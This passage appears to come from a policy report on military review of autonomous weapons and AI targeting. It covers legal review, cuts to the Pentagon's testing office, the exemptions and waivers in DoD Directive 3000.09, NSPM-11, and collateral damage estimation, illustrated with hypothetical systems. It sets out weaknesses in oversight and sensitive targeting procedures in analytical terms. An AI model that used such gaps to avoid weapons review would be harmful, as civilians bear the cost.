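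McKee and Colclough call the Army's centralised legal office a single point of failure and suggest several ways to ease its workload. Lawyers in combat units could carry out preliminary reviews and send them up for final approval. Headquarters could review a basic system once and let legal staff in the theatre of war review its modifications. A board at headquarters could sort requests, perhaps with AI, and deal with the critical ones first. Meier also wants to move reviews closer to the front, with help from the lawyers who do them now.

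A brigade's lawyer is well placed to notice that soldiers have begun using a drone for a new purpose, but probably can't tell whether a retrained detector has become worse at recognising trailers. The lawyer also works beside a commander who wants the update before tomorrow's attack. Reviewing the basic system centrally and its changes locally looks like the best option, provided the central review sets numerical limits and the local lawyer receives test results to compare with them.

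### Testing capacity and standards in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon's guidance on testing became more detailed as the office that oversees operational tests shrank. In December 2024 that office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2024). Two guidebooks on developmental testing followed in February and September 2025.

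On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress had created the office in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons. Hegseth's memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), says a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. The order cut the office from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30 (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*) and ended contractor support within seven days.

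*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), credits the reorganisation with streamlining some processes but concludes that it reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff told the auditors that they had been given more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know, and that the loss of expertise made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by January 2026. In the land warfare group, which would probably oversee a munition like System B, GAO counted 19 positions before the order and 5 in January. The number of programmes the testing office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year.

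A programme that drops off the list must still test its weapons, because Directive 3000.09 applies whether or not the office oversees them, but it loses the independent check on whether the tests were hard enough. That loss matters most for programmes on the "middle tier", the Pentagon's faster acquisition route. The office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such efforts in February 2026, Scanlon reports, and its staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid legally required tests.

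Outsiders have also lost a way to see test results, because by the end of July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). In their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), they also mention a problem that predates the cuts. In December 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon's main acquisition policies largely failed to involve testers early, and by August 2026 the department had acted on none of GAO's 13 recommendations. Restoring the old office would therefore not be enough to make testing fast.

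Hegseth defended the general approach in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Faster delivery reduces the danger to soldiers who have no defence against drones. But if testers skip the trial in which System A fires at a friendly helicopter, that error could go undetected until the system is in use at a base, where it would endanger the helicopter's crew.

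*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a September memo on counter-drone weapons like System A. The memo has a joint task force keep the technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for all safety reviews of these weapons, which should save a second base from repeating the first base's work. However, the November version, which Vincent also saw, tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. It also sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's General Counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. Unless officials also record the risk of approving a request too early, refusals will look like mistakes in the records.

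Language models face a tighter schedule. Under the January 2026 AI strategy, a main criterion for future purchases is whether suppliers can get their latest models into use within 30 days of public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). If testers check 20 of a new model's explanations for System C's rankings every day, they will have checked 600 by the deadline. Even if all 600 are right, that suggests only that the error rate is below about 0.5%. At that rate, staff who read 400 explanations a day could still see two wrong ones daily.

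The White House ordered standardised methods for testing AI in national security in its June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11. The defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit them. Two White House officials, one for science and one for cybersecurity, were to review the methods before any publication. The White House also asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. No methods appear to be public yet, and some may stay classified. Common methods would let one service trust another's results, though someone independent must still check that programmes apply them.

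### Advisers inside companies

Wood and Hamilton doubt that cutting bureaucracy can solve the timing problem, partly because many rules that look unnecessary were written after accidents, some of them deadly. They propose instead that the United States and other NATO militaries place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, available when a company wants advice. Review would then run alongside development rather than begin when the product is finished. The advice would help with legal review, senior approval and testing, since all three use the same evidence.

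The benefit is clearest for things that are easy to add early. In System B's second month of development, a lawyer might ask for a log of every vehicle that the munition assesses and rejects, which engineers could add in a week. If reviewers first ask for it three years later, the munition may not have enough spare memory, and the developer may have to repeat its flights to collect the data. Before the developer pays for 10,000 pictures of clean tanks, an artillery officer working with the engineers could mention that crews cover their tanks with branches. A barrister writes in Pump Court Chambers' *The lawyer belongs at the design table not the final gate* that some weapons reached military units with problems that earlier legal questions could have prevented. The barrister now sells this kind of advice, but the point about cost is sound. Wood and Hamilton add that discovering a fault late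 can force a company to rework every version built on top of it.

The difficulty is keeping advisers independent. An adviser who has spent two years helping to shape System B will find it hard to conclude that the design is unlawful, and may hope for a job at the company. The company can also choose when to ask for advice. It might ask about the warhead, where it expects approval, but not the detector, and then tell the final reviewer that a military lawyer was involved throughout. If only large firms have room for advisers, smaller competitors will learn later what the reviewers expect.

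The armed forces could reduce these risks by paying the advisers themselves, moving them between companies, and barring them from working for a company for some years after advising it. Above all, someone other than the adviser should sign the legal review and judge the tests, and that person should be able to read the adviser's notes, including advice that the company declined. Article 36 places the duty to review on the state, so a government that is party to the protocol can't pass that duty to a contractor.

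Advisers also can't do much to reduce the number of trials. A retrained System B will still need to encounter tens of thousands of tractors, trailers and vans without attacking one. But advisers can make sure that the developer records its test flights properly, so that official testers don't have to repeat them, and they may catch a design fault that would have made the whole series of tests worthless.

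## Senior approval of autonomous weapons

Even if System B passes its legal review and tests, the army can't field it until three senior Pentagon officials approve it. Three officials must also approve it before formal development begins, perhaps years earlier. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out this senior review, which is in addition to the checks that every weapon goes through. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but no newer text appears to be public, so the steps below follow the 2023 version.

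### What the directive covers

The directive applies to lethal and non-lethal autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons at every stage from design to use. All need realistic tests and a design that leaves room for human judgment, but only some need senior review.

The directive does not apply to:

- cyber capabilities;
- unarmed vehicles, such as surveillance drones;
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides manually, for example with a laser or a wire;
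- mines and unexploded ordnance;
- systems that are not weapons.

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies already govern cyber capabilities. Because the directive excludes mines, it would cover a munition that searches for a tank but not a mine that waits for one, even if both used the same detector.

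The directive also binds only the Department of Defense. In a review of the 2023 text, Human Rights Watch points out that it does not cover police, border forces or the CIA, which has played an active part in using armed drones.

### The flow chart and the four exemptions

A one-page flow chart in the directive helps a programme find out whether its weapon needs senior review. Reworded slightly, it has four questions:

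1. Is the weapon covered by an earlier senior approval because it is not substantially different, or is it only for semi-autonomous use?
2. Does it defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, by engaging equipment under an operator's supervision?
3. Does it defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by engaging equipment under an operator's supervision?
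4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a radio jammer might?

If any answer is "yes", the weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process. Otherwise, it needs senior review. Apart from earlier approvals, the questions match the directive's four exemptions.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those that are not meant to work autonomously in any mode. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, notes in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot air-defence systems have several modes with different amounts of autonomy. A weapon like that needs review even if its operators mostly use the semi-autonomous mode, unless it qualifies for another exemption.

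The exemption for defending bases and crewed ships suits weapons like the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has used since 1980. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains that a sailor normally controls the gun directly but can switch it to automatic when more missiles or aircraft arrive than a person can track. Ships in the Red Sea have used it against Houthi missiles. Horowitz argues that such weapons don't need senior review because the ordinary reviews already make sure they are safe.

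The 2012 version required a supervised weapon of this kind to be in the same place as people, who could walk over and switch it off if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version dropped that condition, so an operator may now supervise the weapon over a network. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* concludes that the weapon may still fire if the network fails and nobody is on site. Letting it fire could save a base whose communications the enemy has jammed, but it could also kill people if the weapon fires in error, as Patriot launchers did in 2003.

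That reading is open to question. By definition, an operator-supervised weapon lets its operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, and a gun that keeps firing after it loses contact with its operator no longer allows this. The directive has no specific rule for a lost connection, so one programme could design its gun to stop firing when contact is lost, another could design a similar gun to continue, and both could claim the exemption.

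Scharre also notes that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, added in 2023, isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". In his example, a robot dog carrying supplies has an autonomous cannon for self-defence and wanders near enemy tanks. It could fight them without senior approval as long as it didn't target people. But tanks have crews, so the robot could kill people even if it targeted only equipment.

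A programme that claims an exemption is supposed to give its reasons in writing before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre welcomes this because the acquisition process previously had no formal step for this, and a weapon could pass through it unnoticed. However, the directive doesn't name the official who decides whether an exemption applies, so the justification may come from a programme manager who wants to avoid a long review.

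### Two rounds of approval

Before formal development, the programme needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. All three must approve at each stage, so any one of them can stop the weapon.

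For a major programme, formal development starts at Milestone B, the decision to move from maturing the technology to engineering a product. For other programmes, it starts after the preliminary design review. Horowitz stresses that research, prototypes and experiments before that point need no senior approval. System B's developer could therefore test-fly a munition before any of the three officials has reviewed it. Using the same prototype in a war would count as fielding, because the definition covers any operational use, however the department acquired the weapon.

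The officials verify seven things in each round. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time and area | The weapon will stay within the commander's limits, or else stop or ask the operator | No separate check |
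| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate check |
| Failures and tampering | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Protections are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance, and engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct faults |
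| Training | No separate check | Operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine, and use them |
| Controls and displays | No separate check | Trained operators can readily understand them |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the department's principles for AI | The use of AI will be consistent with them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | The legal review is complete |

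In the first round, System B's developer might show a launch screen on which the commander draws the 5 km by 5 km box, a timer that disarms the munition after 30 minutes, and an estimate of how often the munition would mistake a tractor for a tank. Most of this evidence would be drawings, plans and results from prototypes. In the second round, officials would want evidence that ordinary artillery crews draw the box in the right place when they are tired, and that technicians can correct a faulty detector in every stored munition within a reasonable time.

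The second-round list has no separate entries for the limits on time and area or the risk to non-targets. Officials can still ask about them, since the directive's general policy calls for tests that give sufficient confidence in the limits. But the list doesn't prompt anyone to compare the first estimate with the final result. Suppose the developer predicted one error per 14,000 civilian vehicles, but the tests support a rate no better than one per 1,000. The munition might still seem to have passed every check unless an official remembers the earlier figure, and by then different people may hold all three posts.

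None of the checks includes a number. Horowitz describes the list as a simple checklist based on existing rules, and most of it repeats requirements that any weapon should meet. The main addition is that three named people have to take responsibility for the answers. This has some value because a senior official, unlike a programme manager with a deadline, can insist on another month of tests.

The officials get help from the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the 2023 version created. Its members represent the under secretaries, the Pentagon's lawyers, its AI office, its operational testers and several parts of the Joint Staff. All must be government employees or serving members of the armed forces, which excludes contractors' staff. The group doesn't approve anything, but it can tell a programme whether its weapon needs senior review and help it prepare if the service or agency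 asks. Breaking Defense quotes Kallenborn as saying that the group's usefulness depends a lot on who sits on it, because the questions are technical and vary by weapon.

### The waiver for urgent need

The deputy secretary of defense can waive both rounds of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review would still apply to System B, but no senior official outside the programme would have to check whether the tests were good enough.

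There is a reasonable case for a waiver. If enemy tanks were two days from an allied capital and System B had finished its tests, waiting for a meeting of under secretaries could cause more deaths than the munition's mistakes. But the text doesn't define "urgent" or set an expiry date. A waiver from the first week of a war could still apply two years later, when the army has had plenty of time for a review and the front has moved from farmland into towns. Making waivers expire after, say, 90 days would remove most of this problem without slowing the first launch.

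### When a modified weapon needs a new review

Officials approve a weapon for a particular use, and a modified version may need both rounds again. The directive lists five kinds of change that can take a weapon outside its earlier approval. For System B, they might look like this:

- Algorithms: engineers add software that lets forty munitions divide the tanks among themselves.
- Mission: the army wants to use the munition to guard a border for months instead of stopping one advance.
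- Operating environment: commanders plan to launch it over suburbs as well as farmland.
- Targets: the munition will also attack mobile rocket launchers, which look more like civilian trucks.
- Countermeasures: the army now expects dummy tanks with heated engines, which would defeat the existing heat sensor.

Scharre calls this a particularly consequential addition to the 2012 text. Human Rights Watch thinks it could address an old complaint that armed drones were not properly reviewed because they first entered service as unarmed surveillance aircraft.

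A changed system needs new approval only if the change is substantial, a word the directive doesn't define. Some limit is necessary, because if engineers retrained System B's detector every week and each version needed two approvals, officials would have to consider 104 approvals a year for one munition. But the limit also gives programmes a reason to ask for a broad approval at the start. If the officials approve System B for "armoured vehicles in open terrain", very few later changes will count as substantial. If they approve it only for two models of tank in farmland, more versions will need review, but the officials will know what they have approved.

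The directive also doesn't make clear whether an unmodified weapon needs new approval when enemy behavior changes. The list applies to modified versions of approved weapons, and an unaltered munition may not count as one, even if half the tanks it encounters are now decoys. The directive leaves such cases mainly to monitoring after fielding, which can lead to more testing but doesn't automatically send the weapon back to the three officials.

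### Systems A, B and C

System A is exempt from senior review because it defends a base with people on it, it fires at drones rather than people, the drones arrive within seconds or in large numbers, and a soldier can stop the gun. Vincent reported a November memo in which the defence secretary set out to shorten the lengthy approval processes for such guns. Senior review therefore can't be one of those processes.

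System A's exemption depends on the soldier having time to intervene. If thirty drones arrive together, the soldier may have too little time to notice that one of them is a light aircraft. The gun might then not meet the definition of an operator-supervised weapon, even though it has a stop button. Before claiming the exemption, a programme should have to show in a trial that the soldier can intervene in time. The army would lose the exemption if it set the gun to fire at people climbing the fence, and the commander would then need specific approval before using it that way.

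System B needs senior review. It is autonomous because its commander chooses two models of tank rather than a specific target group. It isn't defensive, nobody supervises it after launch, and its warhead is lethal, so no exemption applies.

Its developer might still argue that it is semi-autonomous, because the directive puts some munitions that find their target after launch in that category. For these munitions, crews must use tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. A missile fired at a formation that a scout can see now, with a seeker that switches on for the last few seconds of flight, fits that description. A munition that searches 25 square kilometres for half an hour doesn't, because a different tank company might drive into the search area in that time. The developer could reduce the search area and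 flight time until the argument worked, but this would also remove much of the risk that makes the review worthwhile.

System C arguably falls outside the directive, because software that ranks buildings is not itself a weapon system. If so, it needs no exemption and no senior official has to examine it, although some proposals for the updated directive would change this.

The depth of review therefore follows risk only roughly. The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does, whether the target is equipment, and whether the weapon is defending something. These criteria are often good proxies for risk. A weapon that chooses its own targets in enemy territory, for example, usually needs more checking than a gun that shoots at incoming missiles over the sea. But the exemptions don't depend on how many civilians are nearby. System A would remain exempt if the army moved it to a base that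 shares a runway with a civilian airport, where one mistake could kill two hundred passengers. System B would need both rounds of approval even for use in an empty desert. System C might send strikes into a city of several hundred thousand people without any senior review.

Categories are harder to manipulate than estimates. A programme manager can honestly rate the same risk as either "occasional" or "remote", but can't easily pass off a searching munition as a base-defence gun. A policy could keep the categories and also require extra approval before a unit sets up an exempt weapon near an airport or inside a city.

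### What the public record shows

Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, and the department reissued it in 2017 without changing its substance. In March 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review".

Breaking Defense suggests there had been no reviews because either no proposed weapon was both autonomous and lethal enough to need one, or any that did had received a waiver. Confusion may also have contributed. Horowitz recalls that many people inside the Pentagon believed the directive prohibited autonomous weapons, so some may never have proposed one. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the 2012 text didn't make clear whom to contact to start a review. The lack of reviews for more than six years therefore doesn't show that nobody wanted such weapons, or that the procedure had stopped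 any.

Officials have since disclosed much less. At a briefing for campaign groups in January 2023, one official declined to discuss individual weapons. That August, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy said the department had "started that process" but that the details were classified. This could mean that a weapon was under review or only that the working group had begun to meet. In September a spokesperson again refused to comment on any particular weapon and gave no reason for the policy.

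No public source since then appears to identify a weapon that has passed, failed or skipped the review. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had not confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, a reported effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, which could eventually need the review.

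Congress should know more than the public. The Congressional Research Service lists three duties under recent defence laws. The department must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, send them a yearly report until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of waivers. The waiver requirement comes from the defence law for fiscal year 2026. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the same provision also requires the yearly report to cover legal reviews.

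Secrecy about a particular weapon can be justified, since an enemy who knows what System B looks for can disguise its tanks. But an enemy would probably gain little from learning that the officials had reviewed, say, nine weapons, approved six and waived one. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the senior review is demanding, a formality or rarely used.

### The dispute over an "appropriate" level of judgment

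Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reviewed the directive in 2023, and most of their criticisms concern how much its wording leaves open to interpretation. They object to the waiver and the lack of transparency, and they argue that neither version of the directive explains what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is or who decides.

The Pentagon responds that a fixed level of human involvement would be wrong for most weapons. If a person had to approve every target, the Phalanx could not use its automatic mode, and some missiles in a large attack would reach the ship. Horowitz adds that officials have resisted campaigners' preferred phrase, "meaningful human control", because many precision weapons already in service wouldn't meet that standard.

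He gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target after launch in places where radios don't work. A commander has authorised the use of force and a pilot has decided to fire, so in his view people have exercised judgment and remain accountable, as with today's missiles. He finds an autonomous tank much harder to accept because of the variety of situations and targets it could meet. He thinks autonomy is generally easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield, and that it is easier to show that software can pick out ships or aircraft than that it can judge whether a person is a combatant.

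The argument against one fixed level is convincing, but it doesn't justify leaving the level unstated for each weapon. In all of Horowitz's examples, a person authorises the attack beforehand. This is true of nearly all attacks, so if authorisation alone is enough, the standard rules out very little. The officials could keep the flexible standard and write down what it requires each time they approve a weapon. For System B, they might require a sighting of enemy tanks less than 20 minutes old and a commander who has personally checked for villages inside the box. An investigator could then tell whether a particular launch met the standard.

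Human Rights Watch also finds some of the 2023 wording weaker. The old version called for testing to "ensure" that weapons work as intended, while the new one calls for "sufficient confidence" that they will. Scharre agrees that this is a softer requirement. But the new wording is more accurate, because no number of trials can ensure that a weapon never fails. "Sufficient" still needs a figure, and the directive doesn't give one. The new version also replaced "shall" with "will", which an official attributed to the department's style guide.

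The directive also changed its definition of unintended engagements, which it aims to reduce. The old definition covered force that damages people or objects the operators didn't intend to target, and the new one covers force *against* such people or objects. Human Rights Watch fears that the new wording leaves out harm to civilians from a strike on the correct target, for example when the strike also destroys a water plant. An official replied that the department had meant to broaden the definition. The rest of the definition partly supports the official, because it still includes unacceptable collateral damage.

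The organisation's deeper objection is that the directive allows autonomous weapons that target people, and those that work without meaningful human control, if the officials approve. It wants both banned. Some of the 2023 changes did make the directive stricter, though. The earlier version limited how long an engagement could last but not where it could take place. The new version also limits the area, and Scharre concludes from this that the department can't field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography.

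### NSPM-11 and the overdue update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update of Directive 3000.09, and ordered yearly reviews of the directive after that. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written with Nguyen, Horowitz says that people already expected an update and that it makes sense given how fast the technology is changing, but that everything depends on its contents.

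The memorandum doesn't specify which parts of the directive to change. The White House only requires the new text to respect the chain of command and be consistent with the memorandum's general policy. That policy could justify different revisions. Agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment under "adoption", which might mean wider exemptions or a single round of approval, but they are also to make sure AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable under "assurance", which might mean more checks.

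Controllability includes the ability to correct a system when needed, but nobody can correct a System B munition once it is in the air. On a strict reading, the munition would need a radio link and an abort button, which an enemy could jam. On a looser reading, engineers would only need to update the remaining munitions after a mistake. Robustness is also demanding because it includes maintaining a level of performance outside the intended operating conditions. For System B, the new directive might require munitions to disarm when the ground below no longer looks like farmland.

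Another part of the policy could make the rule on modified weapons easier to enforce. It says that no company may be able to disable a system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a supplier from quietly sending System B a new detector that the officials had never approved. Nguyen and Horowitz connect this part of the policy to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the department use its AI model in lethal autonomous weapons.

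Annual reviews would be a big change for a document that the department had to reconsider only every ten years. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months, which is an argument for frequent revision. But if System B takes five years between its first and second approvals, the rules could change five times in that period. The developer would need to know which version applies, and few programme managers may ever properly learn a rule that changes every year.

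Senator Ruben Gallego worried more about the first 90 days. In his letter of 12 June, he asked the department to say by 26 June whether it had analysed the risks of a hurried update. One risk he raised was that an adversary could manipulate a badly tested weapon into killing civilians in a country that hosts US forces, so that the country closes its bases to them. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned, because he trusts the armed forces to want weapons that work reliably. That is a fair point about weapons that fail in front of their users, but it is less reassuring about errors that mainly harm other people, which the users may not notice.

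The deadline passed three months ago, and there is no public sign that the department has issued the update. The most recent coverage of its policy on drones and autonomy doesn't mention an update, including *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), from 2 December. The department may be late, or it may have issued a text without publishing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex by the same date, and that annex could contain rules on weapons. NSPM-11 cancelled the previous administration's memorandum on AI but not Directive 3000.09, so the directive's 2023 version presumably stays in force until the department replaces it.

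The new command that Vincent describes gives the department another reason to revise the 2023 directive. The defence secretary announced Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes, and its planners want it to start work by October 2027 with some powers to buy its own equipment. Under the directive, requests for senior review come from the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. The new command isn't on that list, although it may soon want to field more autonomous weapons than any body that is.

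## Approving a strike that software has recommended

No senior official has to approve System C, so officers mostly have to catch its mistakes in output review, when they examine the buildings it recommends. In US practice, an officer nominates a building. Staff confirm what it is, check whether it is on a list of protected sites, estimate the civilian harm and take legal advice. A commander with enough authority then approves or refuses the strike, and someone checks again shortly before the weapon is released.

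### Confirming what the building is

Suppose System C ranks a three-storey building third on today's list of likely command posts. If an officer nominated it because of its rank alone, reviewers would have nothing to check. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes a Pentagon manual that requires a valid target to perform a function that matters to the commander's objectives and to meet the requirements of the law of war. In the manual's example, a terrorist network is an adversary rather than a target, but a front company that ships weapons for it would be a target. The officer should write down what the building does for the enemy, such as "houses the staff who direct the brigade's artillery". Another analyst can then look for evidence against that claim, which would be hard to do if the officer gave only a score of 0.91.

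To positively identify a target, staff confirm that they have the right building and that the enemy uses it as described in the nomination. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) requires them to stop if they can't identify the target. Later editions exist, but this one appears to be the newest available to the public. According to a footnote, which cites feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification.

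The evidence has to be independent of the information that led System C to the building. If System C relied on intercepted radio traffic, drone footage of guards and staff cars adds more evidence than rereading the same intercept would.

The information also has to be recent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want images for damage estimates to be at most 90 days old, though a commander can extend this to 180 days if nothing suggests that the surroundings have changed. Images that old may be good enough for locating neighbouring houses, but they are far too old to confirm a command post, because an enemy staff can leave in one night and a family can move in the next day.

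### Checking the no-strike list

The no-strike list is a register of places that forces may not attack. Its most sensitive category includes hospitals, schools, embassies, places of worship, refugee camps and dams. Homes, markets and power stations are in a second category. To protect a site quickly, a command may add it before anyone has verified it. But normally only the combatant commander, who runs US operations in a region, or a designated representative can remove one. The exceptions are when troops are taking fire from the site, or when intelligence confirms a military use and the strike can't wait. A high rank from System C therefore doesn't end a school's protection.

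But a building's absence from the no-strike list is weak evidence that it is military. Under the 2015 rules, staff start the list by searching a national intelligence database for certain types of facility. An outdated military label, like the one reportedly behind the strike on the Iranian girls' school, would keep a school out of the results, and System C might rely on the same label. Copies of the list can also be out of date. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe staffs that keep separate spreadsheets and slides because their networks don't connect. If one headquarters moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, another may keep planning to bomb it.

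### Estimating the civilian harm

Collateral damage estimation is the procedure for predicting the civilian harm from a planned strike and deciding who may approve it. Analysts work through up to five levels:

| Level | What analysts assume | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Almost any conventional weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2. General analysis | A precision-guided weapon | Precision-guided weapons only |
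| 3. Weaponeering | A particular warhead, fuse and way of delivering it | That combination, or in some cases a smaller warhead |
| 4. Refined analysis | Usually a warhead that explodes underground or inside the target; the strength of nearby buildings | That weapon with those settings |
| 5. Casualty analysis | The number of civilians likely to be killed or injured | Approval at the level that the operation's rules specify |

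At each of the first four levels, analysts draw a hazard area around the target, based on the weapon's effects and its likely aiming error. If the area contains no civilian buildings or other protected objects, the estimate is "low" and they can stop. Otherwise it is "high", and they move to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon make the area smaller.

Suppose an apartment block stands 60 metres from the building on System C's list. The hazard area might reach 300 metres at level 1, 250 at level 2 and 90 at level 3 (these figures are invented). At level 4, with a small bomb that explodes inside the target, it might reach only 40 metres. The block would be outside that area, so the estimate would be low. If the block were 30 metres away, the analysts would have to go on to level 5.

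People can still get hurt in a strike rated "low." At the first three levels, the hazard area ends where a person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of serious wounds. At level 4, the limit is less than 1% structural damage to nearby buildings, because analysts assume people are indoors and that collapsing walls are the main danger.

To estimate casualties, analysts calculate the floor area of each affected building, multiply it by the typical number of people per 1,000 square feet at that time of day, and then multiply by the share of occupants the weapon would kill or injure. If the apartment block has 6,000 square feet, with two people per 1,000 square feet by day and five at night, it holds 12 people by day and 30 at night. If the weapon would kill or injure half of them, the estimate is 6 casualties by day and 15 at night.

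A building with both military and civilian uses always needs level 5. If the enemy staff occupies the ground floor and families live above, analysts count everyone inside as a civilian unless they have more specific intelligence.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against presenting the result as a precise count. The method assumes that the weapon works as designed, and it leaves out passing cars, people walking down the street and secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition stored in the target. The bigger problem for System C is that the method also assumes that staff have identified the target correctly. If they believe that the building contains only enemy officers but it is really home to twenty people, the estimate leaves out all twenty, and a strike that kills them can still be rated "low".

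When time is short, a forward observer or aircrew may make the estimate and report it by voice. The 2015 rules describe this as a degraded mode with increased risk, and say the approval chain should include at least one certified analyst. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) shows that analysts still learn the five levels, in a five-day course with two exams that each require a score of 80% to pass. NATO, Canadian, French, Australian and Dutch schools use the same material. Instructors introduce automated estimation software only after the exams, so graduates should know the method well enough to notice an implausible result.

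### How expected harm moves a decision upward

Under the 2015 rules, each operation could have a cut-off for expected civilian casualties. If an estimate exceeded it, the target went to a special review that could reach the defence secretary or the president, unless orders had delegated the decision. With a cut-off of 10, a commander could approve the daytime strike in the example, with 6 expected casualties, but not the night strike, with 15. The commander could wait for morning, ask for a smaller bomb, aim at the far side of the building or send the request to a higher authority.

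The Pentagon appears to have dropped the cut-off value from its doctrine since then. The syllabus cites a July 2024 edition of the rules that does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell exactly what now requires a decision to go to a higher authority. Sarah Holewinski, a former human rights adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that such values are critical because they force a conversation about how many civilian casualties are acceptable. The department says that its estimation process is rigorous and that it updates the method regularly.

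Holewinski has a point, but commanders can start to treat the threshold as an allowance. Six expected casualties may be excessive if the building houses only a payroll office, even though the threshold is ten. And a limit on each strike doesn't limit the total. If System C helps a staff plan 100 strikes in a day, each with an estimate of 9 casualties, the expected total is 900, yet no strike has to go to a higher commander. When the same staff could plan only five strikes a day, that total could not exceed 45. Forces that use such software therefore also need a limit on total expected casualties, so that a senior commander has to review the campaign as a whole.

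### Legal advice, approval and the last check

Commanders take advice from judge advocates, the military lawyers who serve in commands across the US armed forces. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* finds that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved. A judge advocate can ask the same question before the strike. For the building on System C's list, the lawyer would ask who confirmed what the building is used for, when, and from what source, and how often the software has been wrong about similar buildings.

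The commander then weighs the expected harm against the military advantage, and can refuse a target even if it is lawful and the estimated harm is low. Staff must tell the commander about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind any measures meant to reduce the harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also say that the estimate must not be the only reason to delay an attack on a lawful target.

An approval can go out of date within hours, so staff have to confirm the target's identity again before the attack and check it against the latest no-strike list. Analysts also have to redo a casualty estimate based on people's daily routines if those routines change, for example if the commander approved a daytime strike because most residents would be at work, but the strike would fall on a public holiday. With System C's building, the crew can turn back until it releases the weapon, but someone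 has to be watching and able to contact the crew.

### Maven Smart System

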